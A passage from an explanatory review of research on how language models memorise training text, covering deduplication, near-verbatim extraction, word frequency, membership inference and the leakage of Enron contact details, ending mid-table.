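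However, deduplication did not help for passages that originally had more than about 100 copies. Passages with at least 408 original copies were the easiest to extract after deduplication. This is compatible with the large fall in unprompted output, because few passages have so many copies and Kandpal and colleagues counted each stretch only once, however often the model produced it. Deduplication may also have made the model less likely to start such a passage unprompted, even if it could still finish it.

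Carlini and colleagues suggest that the deduplication missed some near-duplicates. The *Mosaic Memory* experiments show how easily that can happen. With four evenly spread changes in 100 tokens, the longest stretch shared by any two of the ten versions averaged 41 tokens, too short for a rule that looks for 50-token matches. The detection score was still 0.86. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a 50-token rule applied to SlimPajama would leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each of their heavily copied sequences.

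Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, went further and removed every exact copy. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether they reproduced the next 25. A model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these sequences exactly. The researchers deleted all exact occurrences of completed sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

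Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for near-duplicates of a random selection of these sequences and found some for each. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target. About 1% of the sequences survived that filter, and those were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-duplicates and predictable text therefore seem to explain what remained after exact copies were removed.

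In a second experiment, they trained existing models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a recent text that the models were very unlikely to have seen. Even with every second token replaced by a random one, at positions that varied between versions, a model with only half a billion weights could reproduce the original word for word. This suggests a weakness in Goldfish loss, the method described earlier that skips some tokens during training. If it skips different tokens in each near-duplicate, the model can learn the whole passage by combining them. The experiment used far more versions than most passages have, so it shows that this can happen but not that it usually does.

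Researchers disagree about what follows from such results. Liu and colleagues doubt that any definition based on overlapping runs of tokens can settle whether a text was in the training data, because someone can always construct data that evades it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that a corpus with a near-duplicate of a passage effectively contains the passage. They fix a tolerance in advance and count a passage as training text if the corpus contains anything within that distance. The new passages used for comparison must have no match that close in the corpus. This is a sensible fix for natural text, but the result still depends on the tolerance.

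The table compares a 100-token passage with a variant in which four evenly spread tokens are changed, using five possible rules for what counts as a copy. This difference barely affected memorisation in the *Mosaic Memory* experiment.

| Rule for sameness | Is the variant a copy? |
|---|---|
| All 100 tokens match | No |
| The two share a run of 50 tokens | Usually not |
| The overlap in five-token runs is at least 80% | No |
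| At most four tokens differ | Yes |
| The two share any run of five tokens | Yes |

The third rule divides the number of five-token runs found in both texts by the number found in either. A 100-token passage has 96 such runs, and each well-separated change alters five of them. Four changes leave 76 shared runs out of 116, an overlap of 66%. Only variants with one or two such changes would pass.

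*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used this third rule alongside exact matching. The study concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller collection. In collections with many duplicates, the combined counts explained most of the memorisation. For Enron emails and chatbot conversations, the counts and simple features of the text were better than measurements taken from the models at predicting what two of the models would memorise. A duplicate count can therefore help predict memorisation when it includes near-duplicates and the data contains many of them.

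Developers now often look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes removing about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, which left 40.21 billion. A second stage grouped near-duplicates and kept one document from each group. Many of the smallest groups held documents that differed only in formatting or a few words. This method compares whole documents, as SlimPajama's did, so it can miss a passage copied into otherwise different pages. The developers then repeated selected documents on purpose, so a count of copies made before that step would be too low.

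### Near-verbatim output

The standard extraction test requires an exact match, so it can make heavily duplicated text look safe from extraction. Carlini and colleagues found that their largest model failed to complete some passages that appear thousands of times in the Pile. In many of these cases, the output differed only in characters that did not affect the meaning.

The standard test can reject an exact copy of training text. The same beginning may occur in several documents with different continuations, and the test accepts only the continuation of the passage that the researchers sampled. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched that continuation, but in 32.6% of cases the prompt and output together occurred somewhere in the corpus. The test therefore counted about half of the verbatim reproductions as failures.

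Allowing small differences is straightforward when checking a single output but hard when calculating a probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a given 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions. Cooper and colleagues' study of near-verbatim extraction uses beam search to avoid checking them all. At each step, the program keeps only the most probable partial continuations, typically 20. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the true suffix. Because it may miss some, the total is a lower bound. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples.

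They applied this method to Wikipedia passages and the model OLMo 2 32B, counting a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. Under the exact rule, 1.42% of the passages were extractable, compared with 2.57% under the near-verbatim rule. Some passages in their experiments had an exact probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 85%. An exact probability of zero is possible because the tests allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If one correct token falls outside those 40, the model cannot produce the exact passage, however well it reproduces the rest.

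Whether a small difference matters in the phone message from the first section depends on where it falls. A version with "I'm" instead of "I am" still reveals the number. Likewise, a second message in the corpus is effectively another copy of the secret if it has the same number and slightly different wording, but not if it has the same wording and a different number. The distance measures in these studies treat all tokens alike, so they don't distinguish a change in the number from a change in the wording.

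## Common and rare words inside the passage

People recall common words better than rare ones mainly when a list does not mix the two. An equivalent test for a language model would compare passages of common words with passages of rare ones, holding fixed the number of copies of each passage in the training data. The closest studies either do not control the number of copies or measure something other than exact reproduction. Their results also seem to conflict, largely because they measure memory in different ways.

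Word frequency differs from predictability, which is the probability a model would give a text if it had never trained on it. A phone number written out in words is unpredictable even though its words are very common. "Merchantability" is rare, but a model trained on many licences will give it a high probability after "the implied warranties of".

### Common and rare tokens

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, sorted training sequences into three equal groups by the average corpus frequency of their tokens. They gave GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) the first 32 tokens of each sequence and measured its loss on the next 16, first after ordinary training and again after training with extra "memorisation pressure". The pressure comes from an added loss term that heavily penalises the model wherever a wrong token scores close to or above the right one.

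| Tokens in the sequence | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, extra pressure | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.4 | 27.2 | 5.2 |
| Middling | 31.9 | 26.6 | 5.3 |
| Rare | 36.8 | 29.7 | 7.1 |

Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. Rare text had the highest loss under both kinds of training, but the middle-frequency group had the lowest, so loss did not fall steadily as frequency rose. The groups were also not matched for number of copies, and the common group may have contained more repeated text.

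Extra pressure helped rare text most, narrowing its gap to common text from 4.4 to 2.5. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised more of the rare text, because the loss on rare text had more room to fall and there was no comparison with unseen text of the same three kinds.

These losses are also far too high for verbatim reproduction. If they are totals over the 16 tokens in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, a loss of 32.4 corresponds to a probability of about one in 100 trillion for the exact continuation. Even under extra pressure, the probability for common text is about one in 650 billion. The experiment therefore shows how well a small model predicts typical text of each kind, but provides little evidence about which passages it can recite.

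Prashanth and colleagues measured exact reproduction of 32-token continuations by Pythia models. Among sequences with at most five copies and no simple repeating or counting pattern, the models were more likely to have memorised those without rare tokens. The statistical model also accounted for the number of copies, so this result comes closest to a direct test of whether word frequency affects verbatim reproduction. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are harder to memorise because they start with a low probability. An exact-match test magnifies this difficulty, because a passage fails if the model misses one token, even when all the others are easy.

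Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, found a less regular pattern. They scored Pythia's output by the share of the true continuation's two-token runs that it contained, and counted a sequence as memorised if it scored above 0.5. Among sequences that the 12-billion-weight model had not memorised, the score fell from 0.15 to 0.05 as average token frequency rose from its lowest level, then climbed to 0.4 at the highest frequencies. Among memorised sequences, it fell gradually from 0.80 to 0.71 as frequency rose.

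The dip near the rare end looks a little like the check-mark curve in human free recall, but it is weak evidence for a parallel because the number of copies was not held constant. Zhang and colleagues infer that frequency matters less for memorised text. This is hard to judge because they grouped the sequences by the same score they then compared.

### The same words in a different order

Huang and colleagues separated predictability from word frequency by shuffling passages. Besides the single-presentation test described earlier, they compared 100 web passages with shuffled versions after repeated presentations. Both versions contain the same words, so any difference in the results must come from word order. The researchers continued training two Pythia models from three points in their original training, inserting both kinds of passage at the same rate. They presented each passage 40 times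 to the smaller model, which has 160 million weights, and 20 times to the larger one, which has 2.8 billion.

In five of the six combinations of model and starting point, the models reproduced longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. Word order therefore affects reproduction even when word frequency and the number of presentations are the same. Predictability also explains T5's unexpected success with the mostly blank sequences described earlier.

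The result counts against the theory that unusual text might be easy to memorise because a rare combination of tokens leads the model to one particular passage. Shuffled text is full of rare combinations, so the models should have reproduced more of it than of the original text, but they reproduced less. When they did memorise a shuffled passage, though, their predictions of it improved faster during training than their predictions of the originals, so they may have learned more from the shuffled text.

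### Random strings

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, used random letters instead of ordinary language. They trained models on 1,024-letter strings drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters, showing a model the same string 100 times. A string's entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify its next letter. For *ℓ* equally likely letters, this is log₂ *ℓ*, or 1 bit for a two-letter alphabet and 4.7 bits for 26 letters.

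Most of the models went through two phases. At first they learned which letters the string used and guessed among them, which gave 50% accuracy with two letters and about 4% with 26. They began to learn the sequence itself only in the second phase, when accuracy on the varied strings overtook accuracy on the simple ones. Strings with 13 or 26 different letters were the first to reach full accuracy. Two of the three main models had not fully memorised the strings with two or four different letters after 100 presentations.

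In another test, every string used the full alphabet, but "a" was more common in some strings than in others. The strings with more "a"s were again easier to guess at first and slower to memorise, so a very common token slowed memorisation in this setting.

Speicher and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for many of their findings. One possible explanation is that a varied string makes it easier to tell one position from another. A 26-letter alphabet allows 17,576 three-letter sequences, so any three-letter sequence in a 1,024-letter string usually occurs there only once. With a two-letter alphabet, even a ten-letter sequence often occurs more than once, so the model needs more of the preceding letters to predict the next one.

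This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues', because a low-entropy string can still be hard to reproduce. If a string uses only two different letters and a model guesses each one with 50% accuracy, it has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of getting 50 in a row right. Predictability makes exact reproduction easy only when nearly every token is close to certain, as in a blank sequence or a standard legal phrase.

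### Counting the bits saved

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, proposed a measure that subtracts what a model could have predicted anyway. It rests on the link between prediction and compression: a text to which a model gives probability *p* can be compressed to about −log₂ *p* bits with that model's help. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the reference gives the passage probability *q*, then

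bits saved = log₂(max(*p*, *q*) / *q*)

The measure is zero when the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference. In the experiments on ordinary text, the reference was a model trained on a much larger collection that included the same passages. This reference may have memorised a little of them, which would make the measure slightly too low.

A model can compress random text only by memorising it, because the text has no patterns to predict. Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data they trained on. At that rate, a model with a million weights can memorise about 5,100 of these sequences. A passage of ordinary prose takes up less capacity, because the model can predict part of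 it from general knowledge of the language.

The researchers then trained a model with 20 million weights on 65,536 short passages of web text, after removing all duplicates. Among the passages on which the model saved any bits, it saved more on those with rarer words. This seems to contradict Prashanth and colleagues' finding that rare tokens make memorisation less likely.

An example with invented probabilities shows how both can be right. Suppose two continuations are each 10 tokens long, one a stock phrase and the other a string of arbitrary codes. For simplicity, every token within a continuation has the same probability.

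| | Stock phrase | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, reference model | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Probability per token, trained model | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Probability of all 10 tokens, reference model | 11% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Probability of all 10 tokens, trained model | 60% | 0.01% |
| Bits saved | 2.5 | 53 |

Measured by exact reproduction, the trained model remembers the stock phrase far better than the codes, producing the phrase on 60% of tries and the codes on one in 10,000. Measured by bits saved, it has memorised about 20 times as much of the codes as of the phrase. The reference model would also pass the standard extraction test on the stock phrase, since a token with a probability of 0.8 is always the most likely one. An exact-match test counts the trained model's full 60% as memorisation, while the bits-saved measure counts only the improvement over the reference model's 11%.

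The bits-saved measure has its own bias. A model can save at most the bits that the reference model leaves unpredicted, which is 3.2 bits for the stock phrase and 66 for the codes. Predictable passages therefore cannot score highly, even if the model has memorized them perfectly, so part of the correlation with rare words comes from the measure itself. A passage can also score highly without being easy to extract, as the codes do.

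Seventeen of the 20 most memorised passages in Morris and colleagues' experiment contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was supposed to be English. They are therefore limited evidence about rare English words. The reference model presumably predicted the foreign text badly, so memorising it could save many bits.

In the same study, exact reproduction was a poor sign of memorisation when the training data contained no duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every passage in it from the first 32 tokens. With larger sets, the share they could complete fell until it almost matched the share for passages they had never seen. At that point, the exact-match test was detecting only predictable text.

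### Distinctive beginnings

The choice of measure does not explain everything. The passage with the rarest words in Morris and colleagues' data was a Japanese sentence about a hostel. Such text is very unpredictable for a model trained on English, yet the model could recite all of it exactly from a single token.

Prashanth and colleagues analysed the beginning of a sequence separately from its continuation, and their results suggest a reason. In all three of their classes, the models were more likely to have memorised sequences with predictable continuations. They were also more likely to have memorised sequences with *unpredictable* beginnings, except in text that follows a repeating or counting pattern. The researchers' explanation is that an unusual beginning often occurs before only one continuation, so it identifies that continuation. In a mostly English collection, a single Japanese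 character may be enough to do this.

This is loosely like Popov and Reder's idea that common words make poor cues. The words "call me on" come before thousands of different phone numbers, so they don't help a model predict which one follows. This could also reconcile the label theory with the shuffling experiment. A distinctive beginning may help a model find a passage, but shuffling also makes the continuation unpredictable and therefore harder to reproduce.

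The finding about continuations is partly circular. Prashanth and colleagues measured predictability with models that had already trained on the text, and a model assigns high probability to a continuation it has memorised. To avoid this, researchers have to measure predictability before the model trains on the passage or use a different model.

### Intrinsic dimension and redundancy

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, used a different, older language model, BERT, which turns each token of a passage into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which these points spread out. Arnold estimated it by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest, since the two distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions.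 A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of about 2, while a description of towns and wildlife around an African lake had one of about 9.

Arnold then tested whether the GPT-Neo models could complete 150-token sequences from the Pile, grouped by number of copies:

- With fewer than 10 copies, all four models reproduced simple sequences more often than complex ones.
- With 10 to 100 copies, the larger models still did so, though the difference was smaller. The small models showed a slight preference for complex sequences.
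- With 100 to 1,000 copies, complexity made almost no difference.

If this pattern is right, the content of a passage matters most when there are few copies, which is also when the duplicate count is least informative. But Arnold counted only exact copies. Websites reuse privacy policies with small changes, so the simple sequences probably had more uncounted near-duplicates than the complex ones. Repetition could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of simplicity.

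*Beyond Frequency* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that about 79% of the sequences Pythia had memorised were low in redundancy, which is the part of a text that one could remove and still recover the meaning. Predictable text is highly redundant, so this finding would mean that models memorise dense, unpredictable text more readily.

The labels may be reversed. Redundancy is normally 1 − *H*/*H*max, where *H* is the entropy of the text and *H*max is the largest possible entropy. The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, giving 1 + *H*/*H*max, so the score rises as the text becomes more varied. Neither version can exceed 2, but the paper reports averages between 4.15 and 4.45. Those values would make sense as plain entropies, because the entropy of a 32-token beginning can be at most 5 bits. If the scores are entropies, "low redundancy" means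 repetitive text, and the study agrees with Arnold's. Until someone checks the calculation, the 79% is not good evidence for either view.

### Predicting memorisation without duplicate counts

If a passage's content affects memorisation independently of the number of copies, it should be possible to predict which passages a model will memorise without counting copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* tested this on six collections of text. For each collection, the researchers fine-tuned models on a million sequences in a single pass and recorded which ones the models could complete afterwards in the standard 50-token extraction test. They excluded sequences that a model could already complete before fine-tuning, which removes the most obvious guesses, though more crudely than the bits-saved measure does.

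They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to pick out the memorised sequences using only measurements made before fine-tuning. One measurement was how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. Others came from the model's loss on the sequence. For the rest, the researchers adjusted the model's weights once to fit the sequence, recorded how much the loss fell, and discarded the change. In the main analysis, they removed exact and near duplicates from the classifier's data.

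The classifier's score is its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen memorised sequence above a randomly chosen one that was not memorised. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives the results for Pythia 1.4B.

| Collection | Sequences memorised | ROC-AUC, compression only | ROC-AUC, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.997 |
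| Books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.983 |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.900 |
| Enron emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.985 |

The particular model's response to a text is a strong predictor of memorisation, unlike the text's compressibility. On average, the memorised sequences had a lower loss before fine-tuning, and the trial update reduced that loss by a larger proportion. Predictable text was therefore more likely to be memorised. This result is not circular, because this time predictability was measured before training.

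Despite the classifier's high ROC-AUC, the model had memorised only about 6% of the web sequences ranked in the top 0.1% for risk. That is about 380 times the overall rate of 0.015%. The ranking is more useful for screening. On a new sample, the top 1% of web sequences contained about 95% of those that Pythia memorised. For chatbot conversations, the top 1% contained only 7% of the memorised sequences.

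Removing the flagged sequences before fine-tuning also reduced memorisation. Deleting the top 10% of the code and fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B again lowered the memorised share from 3.72% to 1.87%, while deleting a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. A classifier trained on one model could also predict what others would memorise, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. The properties that make a passage easy to memorise are therefore largely the same across models.

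These results do not rule out an effect of repetition. The researchers removed duplicates from the classifier's data, but the models had trained on the full collections, and the 80% overlap rule described earlier misses many near-duplicates. The study also found that shared phrases mattered. It compared memorised and non-memorised sequences that had started with a similar loss and responded similarly to the trial update. For each sequence, it counted how often eight-token phrases from the last 50 tokens occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. Sequences that the model already predicted well also tended to share far more phrases with the Pile, on which Pythia had originally trained, so their predictability partly reflects earlier repetition.

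Memorisation is probably easier to predict in fine-tuning than in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main corpus. Before fine-tuning, a model has already learned the language, so its loss on a passage is informative. At the start of pretraining, its weights are random, and its ability to memorise changes as training continues. Fine-tuning collections are also much smaller and come at the end of training, which leaves little time for forgetting. The study notes that earlier researchers found it hard to predict what a large model would memorise in pretraining, even using smaller models or partly trained versions of the same model.

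## Recognising a training text compared with reproducing it

People recall common words better than rare ones, at least when each list contains only common or only rare words, but they recognise rare words better. To look for a similar difference in language models, we can treat extraction as the counterpart of recall and membership inference as the counterpart of recognition.

Membership inference corresponds only loosely to human recognition. In a recognition test, the person who studied the words also judges whether they have seen them before, whereas in membership inference an outside observer judges whether the model was trained on a text, usually from the model's loss. This is like timing how fast someone reads a page and guessing from that whether they have read it before. A poor result can therefore mean that the model retained little or that the observer used a poor method.

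The human test also differs from membership inference because people have to judge whether a word was on a particular list, and their other encounters with a common word interfere with that judgement. In membership inference, the observer judges whether a text was anywhere in the training data, so a second copy elsewhere in the corpus cannot lead to a wrong answer.

### Detection and the number of copies

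Kandpal and colleagues (2022) collected text generated by a model with 345 million weights and tested whether three simple methods could distinguish 25,000 new strings from strings copied from the training data. Each method compares how unlikely a string is under the model with some measure of how easy the string is, such as how unlikely it is under a second model. For strings with a single copy in the training data, all three methods scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For strings with many copies, the best method reached 0.90.

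About one generated string in 1,000 came from the training data, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also tested detection with false alarms limited to 0.1% of new strings. The best method then detected 10% of the single-copy strings and up to 60% of the much-repeated ones. Guessing at that limit would detect 0.1%, so a few single-copy strings must have stood out, although most looked like new text. Even a 60% detection rate has limited use here, because in a million generated strings an observer would find 600 of the 1,000 copied ones and wrongly flag 999 others.

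Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their Hubble models. They had chosen the inserted texts at random, so the unseen texts were of the same kind as the inserted ones. The table gives detection scores based on loss alone for their 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Short biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
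| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling all the inserted book passages gives a score of 0.63, which hides a range from near guessing to perfect detection.

The scores also depend on the observer's method. Min-K%++, which concentrates on the tokens the model predicted least well, scored 0.62 on book passages with four copies, better than loss did. But its score fell from 0.99 at 64 copies to 0.95 at 256. More copies presumably did not weaken the model's memory of the passages, so the fall probably reflects a weakness in the method.

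Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger method in their study of membership inference. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. For each text, they compared the tested model's loss with the losses of reference models that had and had not trained on it. After a single pass over the training data, a model with 140 million weights had a detection score of 0.683. Removing duplicates barely changed the score (0.680), probably because this deleted only about 4% of the texts. Text that a model has seen once can therefore be somewhat detectable, and the near-chance results above partly reflect weaker methods. The texts were also longer than Kandpal and colleagues' strings, averaging about 400 tokens, and longer texts tended to be easier to detect.

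Training texts were much easier to detect after repeated passes. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same kind of model on about 524,000 texts, the detection score was 0.60 after one pass, 0.86 after two and nearly perfect after 13.

More copies therefore help both detection and reproduction, unlike word frequency in people.

### Rare words in detection

A closer counterpart to the human effect would be a difference between texts with common words and texts with rare ones. Hayes and colleagues found that the training texts their method detected most reliably had higher TF-IDF scores on average. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. Because the method compares results for each text with those from models that did not train on it, the general predictability of common words should not distort the result much. But the texts detected most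 reliably were also longer, which may account for part of the difference.

According to *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), much of the evidence that a model has trained on a text comes from tokens that are hard to predict. The paper compared a trained model with a reference model on examples from clinical notes and film reviews. About 91% of the hard tokens became more probable in texts the model had trained on, compared with about 70% in new texts. Averaging over a whole text dilutes this difference. Hard tokens are not always rare words, but the result fits the earlier finding that models save more bits on passages with rarer words.

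There is also some evidence that common words can cause false alarms, where a new text is labelled as training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, studied an older method, Min-K% Prob, which labels a text as training data if even its least probable tokens are fairly probable. New texts made of common words can easily pass this test. In an invented example, a new text with words like "boys" and "great" looks more like training data than a real training text with "erudite" and "conundrum".

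Their remedy accounts for how common each token is in a large public collection of text. On book excerpts and the model GPT-3, this raised the detection score from 0.64 to 0.73. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of training texts detected rose from 20% to 34%. The gains on Wikipedia text were smaller, and the score fell slightly for one of four models. These tests used older texts as training data and newer ones as unseen data. Wei and colleagues warn that, in such comparisons, signs of a text's date can reveal whether it was in the training data.

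This resembles only half of the mirror effect. Common words produce more false alarms in both cases, but in people, rare words also get more correct "old" answers. In the invented example, the observer's method misses the training text because its words are rare. Common text gets more "yes" answers whether or not the model trained on it, which reflects a bias rather than better memory for rare text. A method that compares each text with reference models can correct this bias. Hayes and colleagues used such a method and found that it detected texts with uncommon words better.

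Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens made exact reproduction less likely. The two findings look rather like the human pattern, with rare words making a text harder to reproduce but easier to detect. However, they come from different models and texts, and neither study varied word frequency while holding everything else constant.

If the resemblance holds up, it probably has a different cause from the effect in people, which competition between memories may explain. Detection with reference models depends on how much a text's probability increases, not on how high it becomes. Rare text can therefore be easier to detect, like the arbitrary codes in the earlier example, which the model had partly memorised but seldom reproduced. The model studies also have no equivalent of pure or mixed lists.

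### Whether detectable texts are extractable

If the texts that are easiest to detect were also the easiest to extract, an auditor could find likely leaks without trying to extract anything. Hayes and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 texts that their method ranked as most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability of the next 50.

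A text can be easy to detect but almost impossible to extract. Even the most extractable of the 713 had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced on each try, so it would take about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of producing it.

The finding that detection and extraction were uncorrelated is weaker evidence, because the model was small and had made only one pass over its data. Hardly anything was extractable, so there was little variation for a detection score to predict. Whether the method detected a particular text also often depended on the random order of the training data.

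In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) avoided the first problem by studying models that did reproduce many private values. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a value and checked whether the value appeared in its output. Some training runs used gradient clipping, which limits how much a single example can change the weights. Across the runs with and without clipping, the models reproduced the value in 3,613 of 19,200 tests.

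The researchers tested whether three detection scores could identify the values that a model would reveal. The model's loss scored 0.691, and a ranking against similar unseen values scored 0.689. The third, Window-Based Comparison, is a recent method for detecting local signs of memorisation within a text. It scored only 0.544 overall, and between 0.468 and 0.791 for individual combinations of model and training method.

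Noor and colleagues contrast this with the method's scores above 0.96 for detecting training data. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the higher scores came from different training runs. In the runs used for the extraction comparison, the detection scores were only 0.51 to 0.74. Still, in Gemma 2 2B after ordinary training, the method was clearly better at telling training values from unseen ones (0.738) than at telling which training values the model would reveal (0.468).

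In this experiment, the number of copies predicted extraction much better than loss did. Based on the reported extraction rates, ranking the values by number of copies alone would score about 0.95 for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B after ordinary training, while loss scored 0.58 and 0.70 respectively. One possible reason is that loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a value can have low loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model hasn't memorised it. But the number of copies cannot separate two values that occur equally often.

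A model can also produce training text that an observer fails to detect. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, the model had generated the strings that appeared only once in its training data, yet most were indistinguishable from new text. Some may have been stock wording that the model would have produced anyway. In a separate comparison, deduplication reduced the scores of two of the three detection methods, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The best method's score barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a model still reproduces after deduplication may be unusual in a way that makes them easier to detect.

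### Memory tests that models take themselves

Other researchers have asked models to recognise material themselves. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on words learned in training. They gave the models 1,503 definitions in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word that matched each one. If a model failed in all 21 attempts at a word, they checked whether it could choose the word from four options.

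For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B always answered "isolationism", but it chose the right word from four options whatever their order. When told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 tries. The models failed to name 15% to 29% of the English words. Among the failures with a clear recognition result, they recognised about 11 words for every one they did not. When given the correct first letter, the models named 62% of these words, compared with 11% when they just tried again.

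Models can therefore recognise many words that they fail to produce, as people can when a word is on the tip of the tongue. But choosing a word that fits a definition is different from recognising a text from the training data, and a model can also choose correctly by reasoning. When the researchers replaced the right English answer with another word that suited the definition, models chose that word 29% to 41% of the time. Xia and colleagues found that rarer answers made the wrong options easier to rule out, so rare words are not a good test of memory here either.

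Studies closer to the human list experiments put the material to be remembered in the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of facts about who or what was where, then asked whether particular pairings had been on the list. In one experiment with GPT-4.1, they used invented names for objects and places and varied the number of facts each name appeared in from 1 to 20. As that number rose, the model still correctly recognised about 97% to 99% of the old pairings, but the share of new pairings it wrongly identified as old rose from 17% to 53%.

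Names that appear in many facts are a little like common words, which people have seen often. Again, only the false-alarm half of the mirror effect appeared. When Cao and colleagues replaced the people and places with nonsense strings, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.4% to 96.8%. That test compares words with non-words, so it does not show whether rare words differ from common ones.

Models often score too high for such a difference to show. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. In one task, participants saw a series of words and judged whether each had appeared before. The models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. They could repeat 20 digits, while people managed about seven on average. Telling the models to imitate a forgetful person usually changed their scores little. Their scores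 became more human-like when they had to answer from at most four short notes instead of the original material.

The notes made a difference because a model normally has the whole prompt available when it answers, like a person who keeps the word list on the desk. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine attention with a recurrent part, which carries forward a compressed summary of the text. When four models relied on the recurrent part alone, they wrongly identified words as having been on a list that contained only related words, with false alarm rates from 45% to 99%.

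The list studies put the studied material in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged, so even a clear advantage for rare words would not be evidence about how models remember their training data. A direct test would insert passages of common words and passages of rare words into a training corpus, matched for length and number of copies, and then measure both detection and extraction.

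## Whether copy counts explain the risk for sensitive passages

Most of the text in the experiments described so far would be harmless if a model repeated it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) instead tested real people's contact details and counted how often each one occurs in the training data.

### Contact details in the Enron emails

The contact details came from the Enron emails, about half a million messages from a US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The emails are public, and the Pile includes a processed version of them. Makhlouf and colleagues listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both versions.

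The experiment covered seven models trained on the Pile, the largest with 6 billion weights. In some runs, the asker knew only the layout of an email. In others, the asker knew no training text but steered the model towards contact details. In a third group, the asker knew the first twelve words of real training emails. Each of the 63 runs had 5,000 queries, for 315,000 outputs in total. A value counted as recovered if it appeared in at least one output.

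Most of the contact details the models produced were not on the list. In one setting, a model with 1.3 billion parameters generated an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, and only 27 of them were on the list. Across all runs, though, the models produced 1,843 listed email addresses and 1,091 listed phone numbers.

Among four Pythia models that differ only in size, the number of real addresses revealed per run rose from 1 at 70 million weights to 263 at 1.4 billion. Knowing some training text made little difference for addresses. The largest model produced 374 per run when the asker knew only the layout of an email and 413 when the asker knew how real emails began. The difference was greater for phone numbers, which rose from 76 to 180.

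The table groups the values by how often they occur in the training data.

| Copies | Email addresses recovered | Share | Phone numbers recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 | 0.2% | 8 of 564 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 | 0.3% | 135 of 8,566 | 1.6% |
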